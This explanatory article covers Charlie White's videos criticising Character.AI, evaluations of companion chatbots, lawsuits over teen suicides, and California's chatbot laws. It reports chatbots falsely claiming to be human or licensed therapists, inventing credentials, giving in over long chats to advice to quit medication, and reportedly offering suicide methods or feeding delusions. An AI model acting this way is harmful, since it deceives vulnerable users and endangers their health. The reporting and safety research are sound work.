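# Charlie White's Character.AI videos and the debate over regulating companion chatbots

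## White's two videos on Character.AI and the reply to them

Charlie White, an American YouTuber, made two videos in autumn 2024 about Character.AI, a service on which people talk to artificial characters. He was responding to news of the suicide of a 14-year-old user, Sewell Setzer III, and argued that it is irresponsible to build chatbots that insist they are human. His videos came early in a dispute over companion chatbots, which are AI systems built for continuing, human-like social or emotional relationships with their users. The dispute has since reached the American courts, the California legislature and the Federal Trade Commission.

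White was born in Tampa, Florida, in 1994 and posts as penguinz0, MoistCr1TiKaL or Cr1TiKaL. On his main YouTube channel, he gives deadpan commentary on internet culture and video games, and he has often criticised online platforms, including YouTube. By July 2026 the channel had 18.2 million subscribers and averaged about 151 million views a month. He has a degree in human sciences and spoke about chatbots as a commentator who had tried Character.AI.

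Character Technologies runs Character.AI, but its users write most of the characters. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) describes how they do it. A creator gives the character a name, a short description and a greeting that opens every chat, and can add a longer description or a detailed definition. A language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, then writes the character's replies. Most creators write very little. Only a third of the characters in the sample had a long description, and only 4% had a definition. The service had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, over half of them aged 24 or younger.

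Setzer, a ninth-grader from Orlando, Florida, died on 28 February 2024 after months of intense daily conversation with a character that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. The New York Times reported his story on 23 October 2024, a day after his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. VentureBeat's *Character AI clamps down following teen user suicide, but users are revolting* (2024) takes the date of death from that report. Some pages give the wrong date, including Know Your Meme's *Character.AI Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, which was written within hours of the Times story and puts the death in early February.

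### What White showed and what he argued

The two videos received little press coverage, and only one known article describes both, Margarida Bastos's *Did a ‘Game of Thrones’ AI chatbot cause the death* in We Got This Covered. Bastos gives the second video's title and a long quotation from White, but not the first video's title or either video's upload date or view count. No transcript of either video has been found.

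Bastos describes the first video briefly. In it, White warned about the dangers of generative AI made for companionship, using his conversation with a Character.AI chatbot called "Psychologist" as an example. Bastos found the conversation worrying and thought it showed how badly the service can blur real life and fiction. She reproduces none of it, so White's questions and the character's answers are missing from the written record. White later complained that such bots try to convince users they are real people giving "legitimate professional help", so it is reasonable to infer that "Psychologist" told him something similar.

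The character itself is better documented if White's "Psychologist" was the famous one, but this is uncertain because Bastos does not name its maker and several characters on Character.AI can share a name. *Young people turning to AI therapist bots* (Tidy, 2024), a BBC report, profiled a very popular "Psychologist" that Sam Zaia, a New Zealander with the username Blazeman98, had made for his own use. The Decoder reported that it received 78 million messages in a year and counted 475 characters on the service that offered similar support. Zaia told Tidy that people wrote to it at two in the morning, when they could not reach a friend or a real therapist, so at least some of the messages came from people who wanted help.

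White called the second video "I Didn't Think This Would be Controversial". In it he held his ground. Critics could "toss tomatoes", he said, but he still thought it "dangerous and irresponsible" to have AI that works so hard to pass for a human being. He described the bot as "fighting tooth and nail constantly to get you to buy into it". Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Some Character.AI characters insist that they are human and offer what they present as professional help or a real emotional relationship.
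2. Faced with that insistence, some users will lose track of what is real and become attached.
3. A company should not build a product that predictably does this to some of its users.
4. So building it is irresponsible.

White did not state the third step, at least in the passage Bastos quotes, but the conclusion needs it. His image of a bot fighting to deceive also suggests a motive, which the argument does not need. Lee and Joseph note in their review of the research that developers of role-play models value staying in character. When a user asks about its training, a model that plays a psychologist well will tend to answer as a psychologist would. The false claim is then a by-product of playing the role well. This makes the claim harder to remove and complicates the question of who built the bot, since a user wrote the character and the company supplied the model and the platform.

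In the quoted passage, White predicts more cases of people getting attached to bots, but none of this is a claim that a chatbot caused Setzer's death. The two claims are easy to confuse because the death prompted the videos. His demonstration could not have settled the question of cause anyway. He filmed a character that called itself a psychologist, while the character Setzer was most attached to was a fantasy queen.

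The evidence on what caused Setzer's death is also mixed. He had been diagnosed with anxiety and mood disorders. Tubefilter (2024) quotes one exchange in which he told the Daenerys character about suicidal thoughts and its immediate reply sharply discouraged him. Garcia's complaint relies on other exchanges, which she interprets very differently.

People who say that his parents or access to a gun mattered more than any software are therefore answering the claim about cause, and they may be right that those factors mattered more. Suicide rarely has a single cause, according to a Singapore study that Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) used to design the tests in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. But a chatbot can be one of several contributors, and White's argument about design would stand even if this one had contributed nothing.

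### The disclaimer and the appeal to fiction

Judging by that title, White evidently met resistance. Bastos does not record what White's critics wrote, so the objections here come from the wider argument over Character.AI and may differ from those he received.

One objection is that nobody was deceived, because Character.AI displayed a disclaimer in its chats that told every user the truth in plain English. A screenshot preserved by Know Your Meme shows that the disclaimer read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" as early as January 2023. White almost certainly had that line or a later version in view while he typed.

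The best reply comes from a test that a reporter, Krietzberg, ran in the same weeks and described in *I downloaded Character AI. It’s profoundly disturbing*. He found the notice in red at the top of the chat very easy to ignore. He talked at length with a character called Detective Haywire about depression, suicide and death. The character never indicated that it was a bot, even when he pressed the point, and no mental health resources appeared. Three dots pulsed before each message, as if someone were typing. The notice's old wording was also weak because it described the content without saying that the speaker was a bot, and a human stranger can make things up too.

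Character.AI promised a revised disclaimer on 23 October 2024, and the later wording addresses that weakness. By January 2026 every chat carried the line "This is A.I. and not a real person", with an instruction to treat everything as fiction. Therapist characters had a second notice that they were not licensed professionals. In *No license required*, a report for two American consumer groups, Hengesbach and Winters (2026) found that the second notice disappeared once the user began to type, and that one character's public profile described it as "a licensed therapist". They call it an open question whether the notices are enough. The new wording weakens White's first premise for anyone who reads it, though users still have to decide whether to believe the notice or the character.

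More frequent reminders might not solve the problem either. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, cites Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo's paper "Reminders that chatbots are not human can be risky". California considered whether the law should require such reminders in 2025.

Beyond the small print, the appeal to fiction holds that Character.AI's users know they are playing. There is good evidence for this. Lee and Joseph collected 2.1 million greetings by about a million creators and, on a deliberately cautious count, tied roughly one character in four to a particular fandom. Someone who opens a chat with Draco Malfoy, for example, knows he is fictional. Much of the rest was role-play around stock plots such as arranged marriages.

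A character called "Psychologist" differs from a made-up wizard because users can follow its advice. To the user, pretending to be a psychologist looks the same as providing a psychologist's services. A 14-year-old interviewed for The Week's *Your therapist, the chatbot* said that she sometimes forgets her chatbot is not a real person.

Knowing that a bot is software also protects people less than the objection assumes. A man whom Iowa PBS calls Scott said he knew his companion was only code on a server, but her words still had a real effect on his emotional state. In *When a Bot Feels ‘Real’*, a therapist named Heath knowingly tried a therapy bot. About ten minutes in, he noticed the visceral feeling he has with actual clients, and he stopped. These are anecdotes, but they count against White's second premise, that people get attached because they can no longer tell what is real. Scott could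 tell and got attached anyway. If that is common, attachment is still a concern, but White's explanation of it is weaker, and a bot that admitted to being software would solve only part of the problem.

In June 2025, White returned to the difficulty of telling real from artificial, this time with video. According to PetaPixel's *YouTuber Cr1tikal Fools Viewers to Show How Good AI Video Has Become* (2025), he opened with 15 seconds of AI-generated footage of himself and then asked who had noticed. Many regular viewers had not. Because he didn't warn them beforehand, their reaction is weak evidence about people who chat beneath a disclaimer.

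### The users' revolt

The loudest opposition in October 2024 targeted Character.AI. On the day of the Times story, the company announced a changed model for users under 18, better detection of messages that broke its rules, and a notification after an hour on the platform. It had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases. It also confirmed that it had removed a group of characters and that users would lose their chat histories with them. One user had already searched for Targaryen characters on 22 October and found no results.

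Complaints filled the Character.AI forum on Reddit and the feedback channel on its Discord server. VentureBeat quotes a user who said that the ban on every theme not "child-friendly" had left the characters soulless, and that the site was never really meant for children. Another, a paying subscriber, had lost months of chats with Targaryen characters, including some the user had created, and insisted that nothing in them was inappropriate. Krietzberg found a user who had relied on the service to cope after a traumatic event and had now lost their stories.

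The protesters reasonably object that restrictions meant for children spoil the product for adults. But many of them proposed keeping children out, and users had been asking for an adults-only service for months. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025. White's complaint, as Bastos quotes it, also doesn't require removing any *Game of Thrones* characters. A rule against claiming to be a licensed human clinician would hardly affect the fan-fiction writers, but they come for immersion, so they would be more affected by a rule that every character must break off and admit to being software.

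Some of the protests also support White's description of users' emotional attachment to the bots. One user quoted by Krietzberg called the deletions dangerous because "lots of us have emotional attachments to the bots" and somebody might hurt themselves over the loss. That risk is also a real argument against removing bots abruptly.

The angry posts cannot show how many of the 20 million users agreed with them, but they fit a pattern seen both before and after this case. Replika, another companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. *Me and My Bot* (2026) treats this as a dramatic moment in the history of relationships with companion chatbots. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 3,300 Reddit posts by people with romantic AI companions, in which explicitly positive talk about intimacy made up only 6%. The posters were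 more concerned with the technical and company decisions that enabled or hindered the relationship. Character.AI's users later revolted again over advertisements, usage limits and guardrails, as 404 Media reported in *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like*.

### Later tests of therapist characters

If a character told White on film that it was a human professional, the service could give an ordinary user the same answer, even with a disclaimer. One conversation does not show how often this happens, because the systems' answers vary from one run to the next, companies change the underlying models, and White chose the character, the questions and what footage to include. He was also an adult looking for problems, so his reactions reveal little about how the same replies would affect a lonely teenager.

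Reporters soon found the same behaviour on other platforms. For 404 Media's 2025 article *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*, a reporter spent weeks talking to therapy characters on Meta's AI Studio, some made by other users and some by the reporter. When asked for credentials, most of them invented licence numbers, degrees and even private practices. One claimed a doctorate and more than ten years' experience. UNC Media Hub's *The hidden dangers of AI therapy for teens* reports that a bot from a third company, Nomi, called itself "a real human being" with a licence to practise psychology. White's first premise therefore holds beyond Character.AI, although neither outlet counted how often chatbots make the claim.

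The closest follow-up to his demonstration is the January 2026 test by Hengesbach and Winters. One researcher searched Character.AI for "therapy", "therapist" and "psychiatrist" and chose four of the most used therapist characters and the most used psychiatrist. These searches would have missed White's "Psychologist". The researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who was unhappy with an antidepressant and the psychiatrist who prescribed it. Each character was tested in one continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages.

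One of the five characters falsely claimed to be licensed. All five promised confidentiality, which the company's terms contradict. The more serious finding emerged only over a long conversation. When the user first suggested stopping the medication, at the 48th message, one therapist character urged caution and asked whether the doctor knew. Fifteen messages later it was praising the user's bravery. By about the hundredth message it had supplied a plan for tapering off the drug, and soon afterwards it advised the user to "forget the professional advice for a moment". The psychiatrist character resisted for longer before it also gave way. A short filmed chat can catch a false claim of identity, which tends to come as soon as somebody asks, but it would have missed this gradual change. The design also has limits, since one tester ran each of the five characters only once, with no comparison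 group. Hengesbach and Winters say they did not intend a comprehensive review.

Academic groups have since automated the conversations to collect quantitative data. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used a language model to play nine vulnerable people, with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders, in conversation with Replika. Across 1,674 exchanges in 25 risky scenarios, 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful. The app's tone was mostly curious and caring and rarely disapproving, so it often mirrored dangerous statements that a friend might have objected to.

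Liao and colleagues, working mainly at Singapore's media regulator, tested Character.AI directly between May and July 2026, using simulated users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The team ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, 120 for every product or character tested, and a second language model marked each reply for nine kinds of harmful behaviour. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five such marks.

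| System | Conversations with five or more harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

These rates can't be compared directly with the much lower 15.2% for Replika in the other study, because that figure counts replies and these count conversations. At 15.2%, a conversation of 20 replies would contain about three harmful ones. Liao's team also allowed several marks on a single reply and tested only users in crisis. The therapist did worse than the bully by seven conversations in 120, which could easily be chance, so the results don't establish that it is the worst of the three Character.AI characters. They do support the conclusion that a professional label made the user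 no safer. All the users were simulated in a Singaporean setting and a single model did all the marking, so the percentages describe how the products behaved under test conditions, not how often they injure people.

The study is only indirect evidence on White's argument, because none of the nine harmful behaviours is a false claim to be human. The nearest is substituting for professional care, which rose steeply in the companion apps once the simulated user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot, scored in the same range as the companion apps, although it was running in its default mode and not playing a therapist or friend. White had said the danger lay in chatbots pretending to be human, but Grok's score suggests that a chatbot can handle a crisis about as badly without doing so. Liao and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the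 effects of training, product design and the hidden instructions a company gives its model.

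## The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

Tests with simulated users can show how a chatbot behaves, but a family that sues must also connect a real injury to a fault for which the company is legally responsible. Families began suing Character Technologies in October 2024 and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025. In 2026 Kentucky and Pennsylvania filed suits that did not depend on any one death.

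### Garcia's complaint and the Texas suit

Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother and a lawyer, sued in the federal district court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (Garcia, 2024), relied mainly on product liability, which is legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective or inadequately labelled product. She used strict liability, which requires a plaintiff to prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the maker was careless. She alleged that the design was defective because the characters imitated people closely and drew children into sexual conversations, when a safer design was feasible at little extra cost. She also alleged a failure to warn, arguing that the disclaimer appeared in small type and that the characters contradicted it.

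Garcia's evidence included a test much like White's. In August 2024, two months before the news that prompted his videos, her side opened an account posing as a 13-year-old. Character.AI recommended a character called "Mental Health Helper". When the tester asked if it was a real doctor, it replied, "Hello, yes I am a real person, I'm not a bot." Garcia says that Setzer had talked to at least two such characters, one of them called "Therapist".

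Garcia's central allegation concerns his last exchange with the Daenerys character, which she repeated to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025). He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia reads this as encouragement to die. The words don't mention death, and a model continuing a love story could easily produce them. But she says he had told the characters about suicidal thoughts before, and she argues that a more safely designed product would have responded to that history.

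Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. They had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model that Google declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to found Character Technologies. In August 2024 Google hired them back in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to the start-up's model. Garcia alleges that the start-up was a way around Google's safety rules and that Google contributed money, staff and technology to it. According to Tech Policy Press, Google maintained that it had access to the underlying models but not to Character.AI's products or data. A Character.AI spokeswoman told Insurance Journal (2025) that there was "no ongoing relationship" between the companies.

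On 9 December 2024, two Texas mothers, A.F. and A.R. (2024), sued the same defendants in a federal court in eastern Texas. They brought the case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, on behalf of J.F., a boy of 17, and B.R., a girl of 11. They allege that characters sexually exploited both children, and that J.F. began to harm himself and turned against his parents and his church. In their summary, one character told him that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The message reproduced in the press was less direct. In it, the character wrote that it was not surprised when it read of children killing their parents after years of abuse. The mothers repeated Garcia's claims and added one under the federal law on children's online privacy. They asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the company had fixed it. In September 2025, J.F.'s mother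 told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that the case was still pending.

### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) therefore made no finding about what happened to Setzer or why.

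The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech barred every claim. Character Technologies pointed to earlier suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, in a passage quoted by Courthouse News. He argued that the chatbot's users had a right to receive what it produced, not that the chatbot itself had rights. According to AEI, an American think tank, this mattered because Garcia wanted a court order that would change the chatbots for everyone.

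Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the company still had to show that the characters' output was speech. It had compared them with video-game characters and social media, both of which courts protect, but Conway said it had not explained how they were alike. She reasoned that speech must express something, drawing on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes any expressive choice after handing a decision to a language model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", and left the question open until there was more evidence. Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had said language models are not speech.

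In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman argues that the judge was plainly wrong. He says that words strung together are speech by definition and that the only real question is who is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Goldman's point about words is hard to rebut, but even if he is right, the company would not automatically win, because the law already penalises some speech, including a false claim to hold a medical licence.

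Conway's second important decision was about whether Character.AI was a product. Strict liability in Florida applies only to products, and courts generally don't treat ideas, images or words as products. The defendants said that Character.AI was a service. Conway looked to a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of the company's app for distracting the driver. The court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not about any idea it conveyed. Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI. She allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, the inability to filter out indecent content and the human mannerisms built into the characters, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

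This gave Garcia a way to reach a jury without proving carelessness. It also extended to Google, because if Character.AI is a product, a company that supplied a defective part of it can be liable too. Conway allowed that claim against Google to proceed, along with one for aiding and abetting. Goldman warns that the reasoning could make any firm that licenses a language model liable for whatever others build with it.

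He also thinks the line between an app's design and its content is illusory. His case is strong for human mannerisms. The typing dots are a design feature, but a character's "Uhm" is both a design feature and a word on the screen. The same is true of its insistence that it is human, which White objected to. His argument is weaker for age checks. He wrote that the First Amendment bars governments from requiring them online, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic sites.

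Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim under Florida's consumer protection law that the characters deceived users by insisting they were real people. She cited characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist" but noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that Setzer believed his therapist characters were licensed. The claim survived because Garcia said Setzer had believed that Daenerys was real. A plaintiff suing over the fake professional help White complained about would have to show that they believed the
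 chatbot was a real professional to win.

The defendants' one clear success was the dismissal of a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The founders stayed in the case for the time being because Conway gave Garcia time to look for evidence that the company had no independent existence. *Litigation Case Study*, published by the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that advised Garcia's lawyers, overstates the ruling by describing it as having "pierced the corporate veil", meaning that it made the founders answerable for the company's acts. In August 2025 Shazeer swore that the company had its own funding, lawyers and accountants and that he had not considered returning to Google until about November 2023. Garcia's lawyers replied that he had been the company's chief executive, majority shareholder and only director.

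That September, the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Colorado, on legal theories similar to Garcia's. Juliana had died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Setzer. Her parents allege that she repeatedly told a character called Hero, modelled on one from a video game, that she was suicidal, and that it kept her talking without alerting anyone. When she used the app, its store rating was for ages 12 and up. The family's lawyers filed a second Colorado case and one in New York that month.

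### How ChatGPT came into the dispute

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and within months was confiding in it about wanting to die. The Raines allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. Like Garcia, they brought claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

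OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, but the Raines argue that it became a companion through use. The model Adam talked to, GPT-4o, remembered personal details, sympathised, tended to agree and invited further conversation. White's argument does not cover this case well, because the Raines do not claim that ChatGPT passed itself off as human. In their account, Adam trusted it even though he knew it was a machine.

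OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied causing Adam's death and said that his full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. It attributed any harm to his "misuse" of the product, since its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safety measures.

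The point about his history bears directly on causation, and a jury would have to take it seriously. The terms of use are a weaker defence, because the law often lets minors disown contracts, and both Garcia and the Texas mothers had done so in advance. A chatbot's maker could also foresee that a teenager would talk to it about despair. The 100 referrals support both sides, because the safeguard worked repeatedly but the conversation carried on each time. On the day of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, the same weakness that Hengesbach and Winters later found in Character.AI's therapist chatbots.

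On 6 November 2025 the lawyers behind Garcia's case filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California state courts. Four concerned suicides, one by a 17-year-old and three by adults. In the other three suits, adult plaintiffs said that ChatGPT had fed their delusions and caused mental breakdowns. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. These cases extended the dispute beyond children and role-play, and a rule that protected only minors would not have covered most of them.

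### What the companies changed

In the summer of 2024, before anyone sued, Character Technologies stopped presenting its app as suitable for 12-year-olds. Its October 2024 safety measures came around the time Garcia sued. In December 2024, days after the Texas suit, the company announced a separate model for teenagers. In March 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of their child's time on the service and favourite characters, which did not include the conversations.

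Character.AI made its largest change a year after the first lawsuit. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s from 24 November. Teenagers could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenarios between characters. Kentucky's lawyers say that children could get around the ban by entering a false date of birth.

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls do nothing for a teenager whose parents don't know about the account, or for adults like most of the November plaintiffs. The timing suggests that the lawsuits pushed both companies to act, but legislators and regulators were also pressing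 them in the same months.

### The states' own suits

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its founders in a state court on 8 January 2026. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) accuses the defendants of unfair and deceptive practices and of releasing a dangerous product to children. It also alleges that characters calling themselves "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" gave minors mental health advice despite having no qualifications.

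Coleman also says the company promised in its marketing that "Characters are good at pretending to be real", but his footnote traces the line to a help page for users who suspected that a real person was typing the replies. The line is therefore poor evidence of boasting, but better evidence for White's claim that the characters were convincing enough to confuse people. It also shows that the company knew this.

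Pennsylvania's case is the closest to what White filmed. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's statement *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* (May 2026) says that a character falsely claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number. A state employee had opened an account and started talking to a character called "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" (Michigan Public, 2026). Spotlight PA (2026) reports that Emilie claimed to have attended Imperial College London and to have practised for seven years.

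Pennsylvania's record is stronger than what survives of White's video, because it preserves the character's claims and includes a licence number that officials could check. The state's legal theory is also simpler than the families'. It alleges that the company broke the state's Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone to pose as a licensed medical professional, and it asked the Commonwealth Court to order the company to stop. The state need not prove that anybody was hurt, but it must persuade the court that the company was holding itself out as a doctor, and not just the user who wrote the character or the model that generated its lines. The company can point to the notice in every chat that the character is not a real person.

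### Settlement, bankruptcy and sale

By the time Kentucky sued, the first private cases were ending. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in Texas, Colorado and New York, and that the terms were not immediately available. About a week later, the company and the families' lawyers promised in a joint statement to keep working together on youth safety.

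The settlement meant that no jury would decide whether Character.AI's design was defective, whether its warnings were adequate or whether it contributed to Setzer's death. No trial tested whether Google was liable for a product built by its former engineers, or whether the founders were liable themselves. Conway never decided on a full record whether a chatbot's output is speech. Other judges can follow her order, but it does not bind them. The policy argument is also unresolved. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that strict liability would discourage AI systems whose benefits are less visible than their harms. The families answer that without it, the people who are harmed bear the losses while everyone else benefits.

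Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Investors had valued it at over $1 billion in 2023. It is unclear whether the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy, because the company did not mention them in its explanation and the cost of the settlements is unknown.

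The auction ended in early December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the models, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney, which had demanded the removal of its characters a year earlier, will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The service is to keep running. The buyer will receive adults' data but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

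The sale still needed court approval, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that state regulators were objecting. The article also listed private lawsuits and state investigations that the company still faced. Anyone who wins money from the company now will have to compete with its other creditors, and buyers in bankruptcy sales can often take a business free of most old claims.

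OpenAI was not part of the January settlement. The Raine case and the seven November suits were still open in California at the start of 2026. Their status in December is unconfirmed but can be checked in the court dockets. A verdict in the Raine case could settle whether a chatbot's design contributed to a boy's death, but it would do little to resolve questions about characters that claim to be human, which remain the subject of Pennsylvania's suit.

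## SB 243, the FTC inquiry and other government action, 2025 to 2026

Pennsylvania sued over the "Emilie" character under a general medical licensing law. By then, California had laws specifically aimed at chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 489, which covers AI systems that pose as health professionals, on 11 October 2025, and SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, two days later. He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Congress took up the subject in the same months.

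### How SB 243 changed in the legislature

State senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced SB 243 in January 2025. According to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*, the bill gained attention after Adam Raine's death and news of internal Meta documents that reportedly depicted "romantic" and "sensual" chats with children. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records final September votes of 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate.

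By then legislators had removed the provisions that would have revealed the most about the products. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill required regular independent audits and required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users' messages and how often a chatbot brought up suicide. TechNet, a technology trade group, later wrote that legislators removed the audits after the industry explained the cost and the risk to confidential information. The final law requires companies to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number could rise because more users are in distress or because detection has improved, and it doesn't show whether the chatbot made matters worse.

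Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reported that child-safety groups championed AB 1064. WIND's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots* quoted a critic who called the legislation Newsom did sign "basically a Nothing Burger". OpenAI praised the signed legislation.

### What the law requires

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer service bots, video-game characters whose replies are limited to the game, and simple voice assistants. The definition depends on what the system can do rather than how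 the company markets it. *Adam's Law* (2026), by the lawyers Eichen and Leong, concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too.

The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available in California. An operator must:

- give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is artificial and not human, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking otherwise;
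- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
- tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI, remind them of this at least every three hours along with a suggestion to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and direct sexual suggestions;
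- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors;
- report each year, from 1 July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its crisis referrals and protocols.

The extra duties towards minors apply only if the operator knows a user's age, so a company that never asks has less to do.

The law also includes a private right of action, so people injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute doesn't explain what counts as one violation, so a long relationship with a chatbot might involve one violation or hundreds.

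A plaintiff suing under SB 243 would not have to persuade a judge, as Garcia did, that a chatbot is a product, but would still have to connect the injury to a missing notice or an inadequate protocol. That could be hard in a case like the Raines'. A company could point to repeated referrals, as OpenAI does, and argue that the law requires just that. The family could reply that the protocol must also prevent harmful content.

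### The vetoed bill and the law on false licences

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that her original bill would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children. An industry coalition led by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) asked for a veto, objecting to vague definitions and "unreasonable knowledge standards".

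Newsom said he supported the bill's aim but vetoed it because its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban", according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign.

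Lobbying may have mattered, but Newsom's reading of the bill is plausible. A language model can produce almost any text with enough prompting. Even the best-scoring system in Liao and colleagues' tests gave some harmful replies, so few companies could honestly promise that their chatbot was not foreseeably capable of one. Common Sense Media held that companies should meet basic safety requirements before offering a chatbot to minors, even if that kept some products away from them.

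AB 489 more narrowly targets AI systems that are presented as licensed health professionals. California already made it an offence to use a health profession's title without a licence, but the law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489* (2025). The new statute, the California Legislature's *Health care professions* (2025), applies those rules to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such a title in its advertising or "functionality". It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each prohibited use is a separate violation.

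The office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, cited chatbots that misrepresent themselves as nurses, doctors or psychologists. The professional licensing boards enforce the law and can seek court orders, but the law gives users no new right to sue. The Medical Board of California was still planning an enforcement code and a newsletter item in December 2025, according to its *Legislative Analysis* (2025).

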